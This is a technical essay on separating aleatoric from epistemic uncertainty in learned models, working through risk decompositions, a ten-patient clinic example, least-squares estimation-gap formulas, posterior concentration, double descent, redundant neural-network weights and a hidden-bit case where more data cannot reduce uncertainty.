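# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in learned models, and what is lost by keeping one fitted model

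## What can a learned model be uncertain about?

A learned model is a prediction rule that a computer program derives from recorded examples. For instance, a program might use past patients' records to derive a rule that turns a new patient's symptoms into a probability of heart disease. The rule's predictions can be wrong for two reasons. Outcomes may be partly random, so even the best possible rule would sometimes fail. Researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric. The examples may also leave open which rule is right, and uncertainty about that is called epistemic. A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects.

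Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty with two questions. Will a tossed coin show heads or tails? Does the Swahili word *kichwa* mean head or tail? Somebody who speaks no Swahili ought to answer 50/50 to both. A dictionary would settle the second question (the word means "head"), but no book can help predict the toss of a fair coin. Practical cases often involve both kinds of uncertainty. In an example they take from Kull and Flach, a weather forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% but be quite unsure of that figure because data are scarce. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore usually described as the part that further information can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty as the part that it cannot, although it is not always clear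 what counts as further information.

The terms are older than machine learning. "Aleatory" comes from the Latin *alea*, dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge, according to risk-assessment material from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. In *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), the philosopher Ian Hacking studied two meanings that "probability" has carried since about 1660, a degree of belief and a statistical frequency. Daston recalls in *The History of Emergences* (2007), a review of the book's second edition, that other philosophers wanted to separate the two meanings, while Hacking asked why people keep conflating them. Engineers who study rare disasters had a practical use for the distinction. The 1996 assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US nuclear-waste repository, separated the chance events that might disrupt the site over 10,000 years from the analysts'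 ignorance about many of their inputs, as Helton, Martell and Tierney describe in *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment* (2000). Machine-learning papers, including *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), often cite another 1996 work, a paper by Hora, for the two terms. Senge, Bösner and colleagues applied the distinction to learned classifiers in *Reliable Classification* (2014) and tried it on data about patients with chest pain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) as a paper that argued for separating the two kinds of uncertainty in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks.

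### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, the training data are N pairs, each with an input x, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and an outcome y, such as whether the patient turned out to have the disease. The standard assumption is that the pairs are drawn independently from one unknown distribution P, which also produces the cases the model will be used on later. A loss function ℓ(y, a) measures how bad it is to predict a when the outcome is y. A common choice for numerical outcomes is the squared loss, (y − a)². For categories, it is often the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome.

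The learner, meaning the algorithm that does the fitting, does not search every conceivable rule. It picks from a hypothesis space, H, which might hold all straight-line rules, or all the settings of the weights in a particular neural network. What one would like to know about any h in H is its risk, the expected loss over the whole population:

R(h) = E[ℓ(Y, h(X))], where E is the average over P.

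Nobody can compute this, because nobody has P. What anyone with the training data can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on those data:

R_emp(h) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, h(xᵢ)).

### Three predictors and the gaps between them

The empirical risk minimiser, ĥ, is the member of H with the lowest empirical risk, which ordinary training is meant to find. The population risk minimiser, h*, is the member of H with the lowest risk. The Bayes predictor, f*, gives for each input x the prediction a with the smallest expected loss, E[ℓ(Y, a) | X = x]. Under squared loss, that prediction is the average outcome among all cases with that x. The definition of f* doesn't depend on H, so f* may or may not belong to H.

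Even f* normally has some risk, since patients with identical records do not all share the same fate. To see where the risk of the fitted model comes from, take R(ĥ), subtract and add back both R(h*) and R(f*), and regroup:

R(ĥ) = R(f*) + [R(h*) − R(f*)] + [R(ĥ) − R(h*)]

The term R(f*) is the Bayes risk, the loss that noise alone causes, and it corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. The difference R(h*) − R(f*) is the model-class gap, the extra risk from choosing from H instead of from all possible rules. The difference R(ĥ) − R(h*) is the estimation gap, the extra risk from having a finite sample. Epistemic uncertainty covers both gaps. Neither gap can be negative, because f* has the lowest risk of any rule and h* has the lowest risk of any rule in H, which includes ĥ.

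Suppose patients fall into two equally large groups, A and B, and 20% of group A and 60% of group B have a disease. The input is the patient's group, the outcome is 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, and the loss is squared error. The hypothesis space is deliberately limited to rules that predict the same number for every patient. The training data are ten patients, three of whom have the disease.

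The Bayes predictor gives 0.2 to group A and 0.6 to group B. The best single number for the population is 0.4, and the best single number for the ten patients is 0.3. When the true probability of disease is p, a prediction of a costs p(1 − p) + (p − a)² on average, that is, the noise plus the squared distance from the truth. The risks follow:

| Predictor | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Risk in A | Risk in B | Overall risk |
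|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f* | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| h* | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ĥ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The total loss is 0.25 = 0.20 + 0.04 + 0.01, and most of it, 0.20, is noise. Collecting thousands more records and keeping the same kind of rule could reduce the loss by at most 0.01. Letting the rule depend on the group could reduce it by up to 0.04 more, but the clinic would then have to estimate two numbers from the same ten patients, and the estimation gap would probably grow. The empirical risk of ĥ is only 0.21 because 0.3 was chosen to fit those ten patients.

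Overall figures can mislead about a particular patient. Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark that a patient cares how reliable a diagnostic test is in her own case, not on average. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) splits the risk at each input x into the Bayes risk at x and an excess risk. It takes the Bayes risk as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty and proposes an estimate of the excess risk as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. In the table, the excess risk of ĥ is 0.01 for group A and 0.09 for group B, so a patient from group B has far more reason to distrust the rule than the overall excess of 0.05 suggests. The estimation gap can even be negative at a single input. For group A, the fitted rule beats h* by 0.03, because h* is the best constant only on average.

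These gaps have conflicting names in the literature. Learning theory calls the gap between ĥ and h* "estimation error" and the gap between h* and f* "approximation error". Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "approximation uncertainty" for the first gap and "model uncertainty" for the second. They warn in a footnote that readers may misunderstand "model uncertainty" as doubt about which single hypothesis is right.

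In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, a preliminary draft they later reworked, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021) point out that training a neural network does not reach ĥ exactly. Training starts from random weights and runs through the data in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. They call this "procedural variability" and distinguish it from the error caused by an unrepresentative sample, although learning theory's "estimation error" includes both.

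They also consider the model-class gap usually negligible for large networks, because a sufficiently wide network can approximate any continuous function. Lahlou and colleagues argue that what training can find matters more than what a network could represent, and that limited computing time, early stopping and the training algorithm's built-in biases all keep training from finding some of the models in the space. This position seems safer if H means the models the learner can actually choose from, because a theorem about some sufficiently wide network gives little assurance about a particular one trained on a few thousand records.

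A wider hypothesis space also has a drawback, because it can increase uncertainty about a prediction. Senge and colleagues draw a few points from two classes that a straight line can separate. Every straight line that fits these points puts a certain new point in the negative class. Once curved boundaries are allowed as well, some that fit just as perfectly put it in the positive class, so the new point's class is less certain even though the data haven't changed. Strong assumptions about the shape of the boundary make the answer look settled, but only to someone who has good grounds for those assumptions.

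### Error is not the same as uncertainty

The gaps are facts about the world that the learner cannot see. Someone who has only the ten invented records sees three ill patients and arrives at 0.3. They cannot work out from the records that the estimation gap is 0.01, because that figure depends on the whole population. If four of the ten had been ill, the fitted number would have been 0.4, identical to h*, and the estimation gap would have been zero. The person would still have been about as ignorant as before, because they could not have known that the sample was a lucky one. Epistemic uncertainty is about how large the gaps might be for a particular input, given the data and the assumptions, so it can be considerable even when the error is zero.

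The opposite mismatch, a large error with little sign of doubt, is more dangerous. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two test photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, as examples of a trained network failing despite a high stated probability. The classifier EfficientNet gave 83.14% to "typewriter keyboard" for one and 87.63% to "stone wall" for the other. Each percentage is part of the fitted model's estimate of how the outcome is distributed for that input. If ĥ were f*, this estimate would describe the noise accurately. It does not measure how far ĥ is from f*, and that difference caused the errors on the photographs.

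### Prior, posterior and entropy

Uncertainty about predictors needs a notation of its own, and the commonest is a probability distribution over the models in H. The prior, p(h), is that distribution before the data come in. The posterior, p(h | D), is the distribution after the data D have been taken into account, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(h | D) ∝ p(h) × p(D | h).

Observing the data shifts weight toward the models that made those data more likely. In the ten-patient example, a prior that treats all constants between 0 and 1 as equally likely leads to a posterior with a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. The best constant, 0.4, is within one standard deviation of the mean, so the posterior reasonably represents how uncertain the constant remains after ten patients.

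It does not account for the model-class gap. Every candidate is a constant, so with data from more patients the posterior concentrates around 0.4, which is neither group's disease rate. Lahlou and colleagues object to the general practice of measuring epistemic uncertainty by the spread of a posterior, because the spread reflects doubt about which member of H is best but leaves out the possibility that none of them is right.

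Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities pᵢ, it equals −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 gamble has about 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. Lahlou and colleagues explain that under log loss, the Bayes risk at an input is the entropy of the true outcome distribution there, and the excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predicted distribution is from the true one.

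The entropy of a prediction does not show where the uncertainty comes from, as Senge and colleagues illustrate with another coin. One person knows the coin is fair, so their posterior is a spike at a heads probability of 1/2. Another knows nothing about the coin, so their posterior is flat, with every heads probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. To predict the next toss, each averages over their posterior, and both get 1/2, with an entropy of 1 bit. Averaging removes the difference between the posteriors, but the two predictions differ after a single toss. If the coin lands heads, the person who knew nothing should now predict heads with probability 2/3, while the person who knew the coin was fair stays at 1/2.

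## How fast does more data shrink the reducible part?

Later tosses would change the uninformed person's prediction less than the first one did, because each new example adds less to what the earlier ones established. For least-squares regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to a numerical outcome, we can calculate how quickly this benefit shrinks because the expected estimation gap has an exact formula.

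### A case with an exact answer

Suppose each outcome is a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise:

y = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d + ε.

The inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero, and the noise ε is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². The hypothesis space contains every weighted sum of the inputs, so h* and f* are the same rule and the model-class gap is zero. The learner sees n examples and picks the coefficients with the smallest average squared error. Averaged over all the samples the learner might have drawn, the estimation gap is

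E[R(ĥ) − R(h*)] = σ²d / (n − d − 1), provided n > d + 1.

Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, cites this as a classical result, and Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give a short proof. Let X be the table of inputs, with one row per example. For given inputs, the errors in the fitted coefficients come only from the noise and have covariance σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. The errors are therefore large in directions where the sampled inputs hardly vary. If the inputs have covariance Σ, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ over all samples is Σ⁻¹/(n − d − 1). The risk weights the coefficient errors by Σ, which cancels Σ⁻¹, so each of the d coefficients adds σ²/(n − d − 1) to the gap.

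With ten coefficients and a noise variance of 1, the formula gives:

| Examples | Expected estimation gap | Noise | Expected risk | Gap as share of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.11 | 1 | 2.11 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.112 | 1 | 1.112 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 1 | 1.010 | 1% |

With 20 examples, not knowing the coefficients adds more to the expected risk than the noise does. Once n is much larger than d, the reducible part is roughly σ²d/n, so ten times as much data cuts it to about a tenth. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 lowers the expected risk by 0.102, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers it by only another 0.009.

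Gaussian inputs are close to the best case. Mourtada proves that, for any input distribution, no method can guarantee an expected gap below σ²d/(n − d + 1) for all possible true coefficients. With 100 examples that floor is 0.110, just under the 0.112 in the table. Other inputs can be much worse. If one input is a rare yes/no symptom, the sample may contain no patient who has it, and the data then carry no information about its coefficient. No method can then guarantee any finite expected gap unless someone limits the coefficient's size in advance. Sudjianto and Burakov found in simulations that their formulas understate the risk when samples are small and the inputs include occasional extreme values.

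### How the posterior narrows

The estimation gap is an average of squared errors, so if it falls as 1/n, the typical error in a coefficient falls as 1/√n. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under suitable conditions and with enough data, the posterior over a model's parameters is close to a normal distribution centred near the maximum-likelihood estimate (the parameter values that make the data most probable). Its covariance is close to I⁻¹/n, where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how well one example distinguishes between neighbouring parameter values. The posterior's standard deviation therefore also falls as 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. The prior gradually stops mattering, and two people who began with different priors end up with nearly the same posterior.

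The posterior for the disease rate from the clinic's ten patients had a standard deviation of about 0.13. If 400 out of 1,000 patients were ill, the standard deviation would be about 0.015, and if 1,600 out of 4,000 were ill, it would be about 0.008.

The classical theorem assumes that the true distribution is among the candidates and that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow. The prior must give some weight to parameter values near the truth, and the data must be able to rule out values far from it. The log-likelihood must be smooth enough near the truth to resemble a parabola. The Fisher information must be non-singular, which means that any small change in the parameters must change the distribution of the data.

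Statisticians have relaxed some of these conditions. *Bernstein–von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension* (2013) gives explicit error bounds for finite samples. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, drops the technical smoothness conditions when the log-likelihood and log-prior are both concave in the parameters. Many standard regression models have concave log-likelihoods, but neural networks generally do not.

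### What more data leaves in place

A narrow posterior is reassuring only if H contains a good model. Kleijn and van der Vaart showed in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) that even when the true distribution lies outside the set of candidates, the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. Under log loss these candidates minimise population risk, so the posterior gathers around h* even if h* differs from f*. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012), they proved that such a posterior is still approximately normal. Their concrete conditions for independent examples, which *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) lists, again include a non-singular Fisher information.

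In the clinic example, 1,000 records with 400 ill patients would put 95% of the posterior between about 0.37 and 0.43, an interval that contains neither group's true rate.

The width of the posterior can be wrong even when its centre is right. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that Bayesian credible sets are not valid confidence sets under a misspecified model, so a region that holds 95% of the posterior need not contain its target in 95% of repeated samples. Suppose somebody estimates an average and assumes that single measurements have a standard deviation of 1, when it is really 2. With a flat prior, their posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√n, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 2/√n across repeated samples. The 95% interval then contains the true average only about 67% of the time, however many measurements they take.

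A restricted H is not always a mistake, though, because the restriction can pay off while data are scarce. Sudjianto and Burakov calculate the risk of a linear model that uses a fixed summary of the inputs. A simple version keeps r of the d inputs and ignores the rest. Let B be the variance of the part of the signal that the kept inputs cannot supply. The expected excess risk over f* is then

B + r(σ² + B) / (n − r − 1).

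The first term, the model-class gap, does not depend on n. The second is the estimation gap, in which the missing signal acts as additional noise. If the learner keeps five of the ten inputs and B is 0.1, the smaller model has an excess risk of 0.49 at 20 examples, compared with 1.11 for the full model. Their excess risks are equal at 61 examples. At 1,000 examples, the smaller model has an excess risk of 0.106, about ten times that of the full model, and almost all of that 0.106 is the model-class gap.

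Systematically wrong outcomes in the training data have a similar effect. Sudjianto and Burakov also analyse a "student" model trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model instead of on real outcomes. More examples bring the student closer to the teacher, but the teacher's systematic error remains. They tested this on 231,521 credit card complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, predicting which would end in monetary relief. A student trained on a teacher's probabilities had the same decision cost as the teacher, while one trained on the actual outcomes had a decision cost 8% lower.

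Training can also introduce bias, because networks are usually trained with regularisation, such as a penalty that pulls the weights toward zero. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation* (2025) argues that this bias belongs to epistemic uncertainty as much as variance does, and that it can seriously distort uncertainty estimates even when H contains the true function. Models trained with the same regularisation may agree closely even when they are all wrong.

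### When more data makes the gap larger

Even with the right hypothesis space and reliable data, the gap may not fall steadily as examples are added. The regression formula gives a large expected gap when n is close to d. With ten coefficients and 12 examples, for instance, the expected gap is 10. With fewer examples than coefficients, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, so ĥ is no longer unique. If gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients in small steps, starts from zero, it finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

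Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, works out what this choice does to the risk. For independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1 and a large d, the expected gap is approximately

(1 − n/d)‖β‖² + σ²n/(d − n) when n < d, and σ²d/(n − d) when n > d,

where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared true coefficients. His example has 1,000 coefficients, ‖β‖² = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The formulas give these values:

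| Examples | Approximate estimation gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

With 990 examples, the fitted model does no better than one that has seen no data and always predicts zero. The gap does not return to its value at 900 examples until there are about 1,053. Nakkiran's simulations, averaged over 50 trials, agree closely with the formulas.

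The first term in the formula for n < d comes from directions in the input space that the sample has not covered, and it shrinks with every example. The second comes from fitting noise, and it grows very large near n = d. Each input vector here has a length of about 32. When 999 examples are already in the sample, a new vector has a component of length only about 1 in the one direction that the others left uncovered. To fit the new outcome exactly, the learner must change the coefficients along that direction, and dividing the mismatch by such a short length produces a very large change. The learner can fit the noise with small coefficients when there are far fewer examples, and when there are far more, a perfect fit is impossible and the noise largely averages out.

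Discarding 90 of 990 examples at random would cut the expected gap from 1.00 to 0.19. The gap is larger with all 990 because the fitting rule requires a perfect fit to noisy outcomes, and so makes poor use of the extra examples. The increase doesn't reflect greater ignorance, since the larger sample contains everything in the smaller one.

Nakkiran wrote his note after he and colleagues had reported that extra data can also harm deep networks. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derived the distribution of the prediction risk for finite samples, with confidence intervals that can be used to check whether a rise in risk is more than chance. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) studies a remedy, a well-chosen penalty that discourages the huge coefficients that cause the peak.

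"Double descent" describes a risk curve that falls, rises to a peak and falls again. The term often refers to a different experiment, in which researchers keep the data fixed and enlarge the model. *Double Descent* (2024) disputes the usual account of that experiment and argues that the curve is due to underfitting, since it appears only if the sequence includes poor models. This objection does not explain Nakkiran's result, because his model stays the same throughout and always contains the truth.

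### More weights than examples

Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, and different weights may compute different functions that fit the data about equally well. The near-optimal set is then large, the predictions are uncertain, and the random starting weights can affect the outcome. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) shows that a very wide network behaves after training like a kernel regression, a standard smoothing method, shifted by the function the network computed before training.

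Different weights may also compute exactly the same function. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies this case in networks with one hidden layer. The Fisher information is singular because some changes to the weights leave the model's distribution over the data unchanged. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem therefore no longer applies to the weights, and their posterior does not shrink to a point even with unlimited data.

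The simplest cause is the order of the neurons. Swapping two hidden neurons together with their connections changes the list of weights but not the function, so five different neurons give 120 equivalent settings. If a network has more neurons than it needs, some weights can also vary continuously without changing the function. In Rügamer's networks, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. Two copies can replace one such neuron if all the weights of one copy are multiplied by √c and all the weights of the other by √(1 − c). The copies contribute shares c and 1 − c of the original output, so the total is the same for any c between 0 and 1. The sum of squared weights doesn't change either, so neither the data nor the usual penalty on large weights can determine c.

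Rügamer derives the distribution that c follows under a Gaussian prior. For a network with five inputs and one neuron split in two, his formula gives a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of about 0.19, and more data do not reduce this standard deviation. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that the prior determines how the posterior is distributed wherever the likelihood is flat. The prior's influence therefore never fades in these flat directions, whereas under the classical theorem it would.

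Rügamer tested the theory on simulated data from a network with five hidden neurons. He sampled posteriors for networks with 5 to 40 hidden neurons, using between 64 and 16,384 examples. As the number of examples grew, the five-neuron network's predictions converged on the true function, while the total variance of its weights stayed constant. The variance vanished within any single ordering of the neurons, so the remaining variance came from differences between equivalent orderings. In the wider networks, the shares c closely followed the predicted distribution. The surplus neurons reduced accuracy when data were scarce. With 64 examples, the root-mean-square error of the posterior's predictions was 0.299 for 40 neurons and 0.220 for five, but with 2,048 examples the errors were 0.204 and 0.203.

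Rügamer counts the remaining weight uncertainty as epistemic. That seems too broad if epistemic uncertainty means doubt about which predictor is right, because two sets of weights that compute the same function are the same predictor. Weight uncertainty still matters for methods that work directly on the weights. In one simulation, Rügamer added labelled examples in rounds. Uncertainty about the function fell below a chosen threshold at round 5, but uncertainty about the weights hardly changed, so labelling would have continued if the stopping rule had depended on weight uncertainty. In another simulation, a network learned two tasks in turn with a method that protects the weights that seem important for the first task. Redundant neurons inflated the importance estimates about sevenfold, and correcting for this lowered the error on the second task.

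These are small demonstrations, and the exact results cover only networks with one hidden layer whose hypothesis space contains the true function. They also describe what happens once the data have determined the function, which even a large dataset may not do. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso and colleagues (2025) studied how uncertainty changes with dataset and model size. They concluded that even the large datasets common in deep learning are typically too small to make epistemic uncertainty negligible.

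## Is the line between noise and ignorance fixed?

More data closes the estimation gap when the inputs, the hypothesis space and the source of the data all stay the same. In practice people change all three. A clinic can start recording another symptom, a programmer can switch to a more flexible model, and either can collect data from a new source. Each change can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty or the reverse, so whether uncertainty counts as "irreducible" or "reducible" can depend on these choices.

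### Noise under one description, ignorance under another

Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes of points that overlap when only one feature of each point is available. In the overlap, even the best possible rule can't predict the class with certainty. Adding a second feature separates the same points cleanly, so the apparent noise came from the missing feature.

The clinic example shows the same shift in numbers. Its rule predicted 0.3 for every patient and had a risk of 0.25. How that risk divides into noise and ignorance depends on what the records contain:

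| Inputs on record | Noise | Model-class gap | Estimation gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Group | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Group and a perfect blood test | 0 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

If the records omit the patient's group, the best possible prediction is 0.4 for everybody. The constant rules include that prediction, so there is no model-class gap. Recording the group turns 0.04 of the noise into ignorance, and a test that identified every ill patient would turn all the noise into ignorance. The patients, the rule and the total loss are the same in every row.

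Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that extra features generally lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because the larger model is harder to fit and needs more data. The formula for least-squares regression implies that, with d coefficients and n examples, adding one input lowers the expected risk only if it removes more than a fraction 1/(n − d − 1) of the noise variance. With ten coefficients, this threshold is 11% for 20 examples and about 1% for 100.

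Engineers had noticed the dependence on the model earlier. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. Two engineers with the same measurements could therefore classify the same uncertainty differently if only one of them knows about a better sensor. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still regard the categories as useful in practice, but they argue that the terms are unambiguous only within a particular model of analysis, a point Hüllermeier and Waegeman adopt.

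### Coins and random-number generators

A coin toss is the usual example of aleatoric uncertainty, but the coin obeys the laws of mechanics. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could arguably predict the toss better than chance. For that person, part of the uncertainty would have been epistemic.

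*What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte et al., 2026) describes the same ambiguity in a pendulum whose starting position is uncertain. If the modeller treats the position as fixed but unknown, the uncertainty is epistemic and a better sensor could reduce it. If a person releases the pendulum by hand, slightly differently each time, the modeller may instead treat the position as random, which makes the uncertainty aleatoric. The classification depends on whether the modeller is asking about this particular release or about releases of this kind.

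*Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a forum post whose author had a language model draft it, argues that all such uncertainty is ignorance. On its account, a being that knew every particle's position and velocity could predict coins, dice and sensor noise, so only quantum measurement might involve real chance, and some interpretations of quantum mechanics deny even that. Commenters replied that chaotic motion magnifies microscopic quantum chance to everyday scale, and that no physical device could carry out the necessary measurements and computations. The post is a weak source, but the second reply seems right for learning from data, because calling an uncertainty ignorance doesn't help anyone reduce it if no possible instrument could remove it.

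*It's all in your head* (2026) makes a more careful argument. Following the statistician Bruno de Finetti, it holds that a probability always expresses somebody's rational degree of belief, even when chance causes the uncertainty. The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty survives even if all probability is belief. De Finetti's representation theorem shows that if a person thinks the order of an endless series of coin tosses is irrelevant, their beliefs are equivalent to believing that the coin has some fixed heads probability and holding a distribution over what it is. Observing tosses narrows that distribution, which is the epistemic part, but generally leaves the next toss uncertain, which is the aleatoric part.

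Pseudo-random number generators are a harder case, because they involve no chance once they have started. The program stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string of bits. Under the cryptographic definition given in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), no polynomial-time algorithm (roughly, none fast enough to be practical) can tell the output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no such algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist. Simple statistical checks fail against them too. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) notes that the compression program gzip would rarely shorten outputs of ten billion bits.

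Suppose a learner must predict each bit from the earlier ones, and the generator has a fixed seed of 256 bits. The seed determines every bit, so the Bayes predictor is always right and the noise is zero. A program with the correct seed built in would run quickly, so a hypothesis space of fast programs contains a perfect predictor and the model-class gap is also zero. All of the learner's error is therefore an estimation gap. A few hundred bits of output would typically rule out every wrong seed, but there are about 10⁷⁷ seeds to check and no practical shortcut. If the hypothesis space contains only the models that the learner can find, it excludes the perfect program and the error becomes a model-class gap.

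Uncertainty about a pseudorandom generator's output is epistemic by definition, because knowing the seed would remove it. But without the seed, a practical learner can't predict the bits any better than coin tosses, even after seeing more of them. Finzi and colleagues therefore define random content relative to the observer's computing power. Their definition is the better guide to what training can achieve, because a practical learner can't reach the Bayes predictor's perfect score.

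### Fixing the setting

The standard reply to all these cases is that the distinction becomes exact once the setting is fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman define the setting as the possible inputs, the possible outcomes, the hypothesis space and the population distribution. Each row of the clinic table describes one such setting, and within a row dividing the loss is just arithmetic. Likewise, if the records omit the coin's initial speed and spin, the outcome is random given the records, even if physics could have been used to predict it.

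*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty relative to the chosen framework, as randomness that the modeller treats as irreducible within it. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining the model. It adds a third category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the variables, categories and model class are adequate. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate such doubt with a coin. Repeated tosses can give a precise estimate of its bias, but the resulting interval doesn't account for the possibility that somebody swaps the coin or that "invalid toss" becomes a possible outcome.

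The reply works for "irreducible" but leaves part of "reducible" open. In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) give the example of a chatbot that can ask its user questions. The set of possible inputs is fixed, since it contains all strings of text up to some length. Even the best model may be unable to determine the right answer from the conversation so far, which suggests that the uncertainty is aleatoric. But the chatbot could ask a follow-up question, which suggests that it is epistemic. Adapting an argument of Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, Kirchhof et al. suggest that the uncertainty might count as epistemic until the chatbot stops asking and as aleatoric afterwards. A definition of "reducible" must therefore also specify what further information the learner may seek.

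### A hidden bit that more data cannot reveal

The preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows how much depends on that specification. It constructs a case in which the prediction itself stays uncertain even with unlimited data, whereas in Rügamer's networks the predictions settled and only the weights stayed uncertain.

Cases fall into two regions, 0 and 1. A fair coin toss permanently sets a hidden bit, J, to 0 or 1. In region 0, each label is a fresh coin toss, independent of J. In region 1, every label equals J. All the training data come from region 0, and the learner must predict a label in region 1.

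The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual-information term, which here is the entropy of the learner's prediction minus the average entropy that would remain if J were known. The learner has no reason to favour either value of J, so it predicts 50/50, which has an entropy of log 2 nats, or one bit. Knowing J would determine the label and leave no entropy. The term is therefore log 2, and by this measure all the uncertainty is epistemic.

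Any set of training records from region 0 is equally probable whether J is 0 or 1, so by Bayes' rule the posterior stays at 50/50 and the term stays at log 2, however many records there are. A single label from region 1 determines J and reduces the term to zero.

Young concludes that two common commitments contradict each other, namely that epistemic uncertainty equals the mutual-information term and that it is the part that vanishes with more training data. By the second commitment, the uncertainty about J isn't epistemic, so it would have to be aleatoric. But the aleatoric part is zero, because anyone who knew J could predict the label with certainty.

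The result doesn't depend on perfect labels. If labels in region 1 differ from J 10% of the time, someone who knows J predicts them with 90/10 odds, an entropy of 0.3251 nats, while the learner's prediction is still 50/50. The mutual-information term is 0.6931 − 0.3251 = 0.3681 nats after rounding, and records from region 0 never change it. Labels from region 1 now reduce it gradually, to an expected value of about 0.146 nats after one label, 0.083 after two and 0.041 after three. Young proves that this expected value is at most 0.6ᵏ after k labels, so it is below 0.01 after ten.

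He therefore divides uncertainty into three parts. The aleatoric part remains even for somebody who knows J. "Sample-reducible" epistemic uncertainty disappears with enough data from the same source. "Mechanism-reducible" epistemic uncertainty disappears only if the learner obtains data in a different way. Where the boundary between the two epistemic parts lies depends on the "acquisition class", Young's term for the set of data-collection plans that the learner may use. The parts have these values, in nats, before any data arrive:

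| Case | Aleatoric | Removable by more of the same data | Removable only by different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label noise | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 10% label noise | 0.325 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 10% label noise, 0.01% of training data from region 1 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0 |

In the last case, one training example in 10,000 comes from region 1. Unlimited sampling would eventually include enough of these examples, so the strict contradiction disappears. Young proves that it holds only when the overlap is exactly zero. With limited examples, though, a tiny overlap is hardly different from none. The expected term is still about 0.35 nats after 1,000 examples and 0.21 after 10,000, and falls below 0.02 only at around 60,000. As a rule of thumb, the sample helps little with this question until it is large enough to contain about one case from region 1. The rare yes/no symptom in Mourtada's regression problem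 causes the same difficulty.

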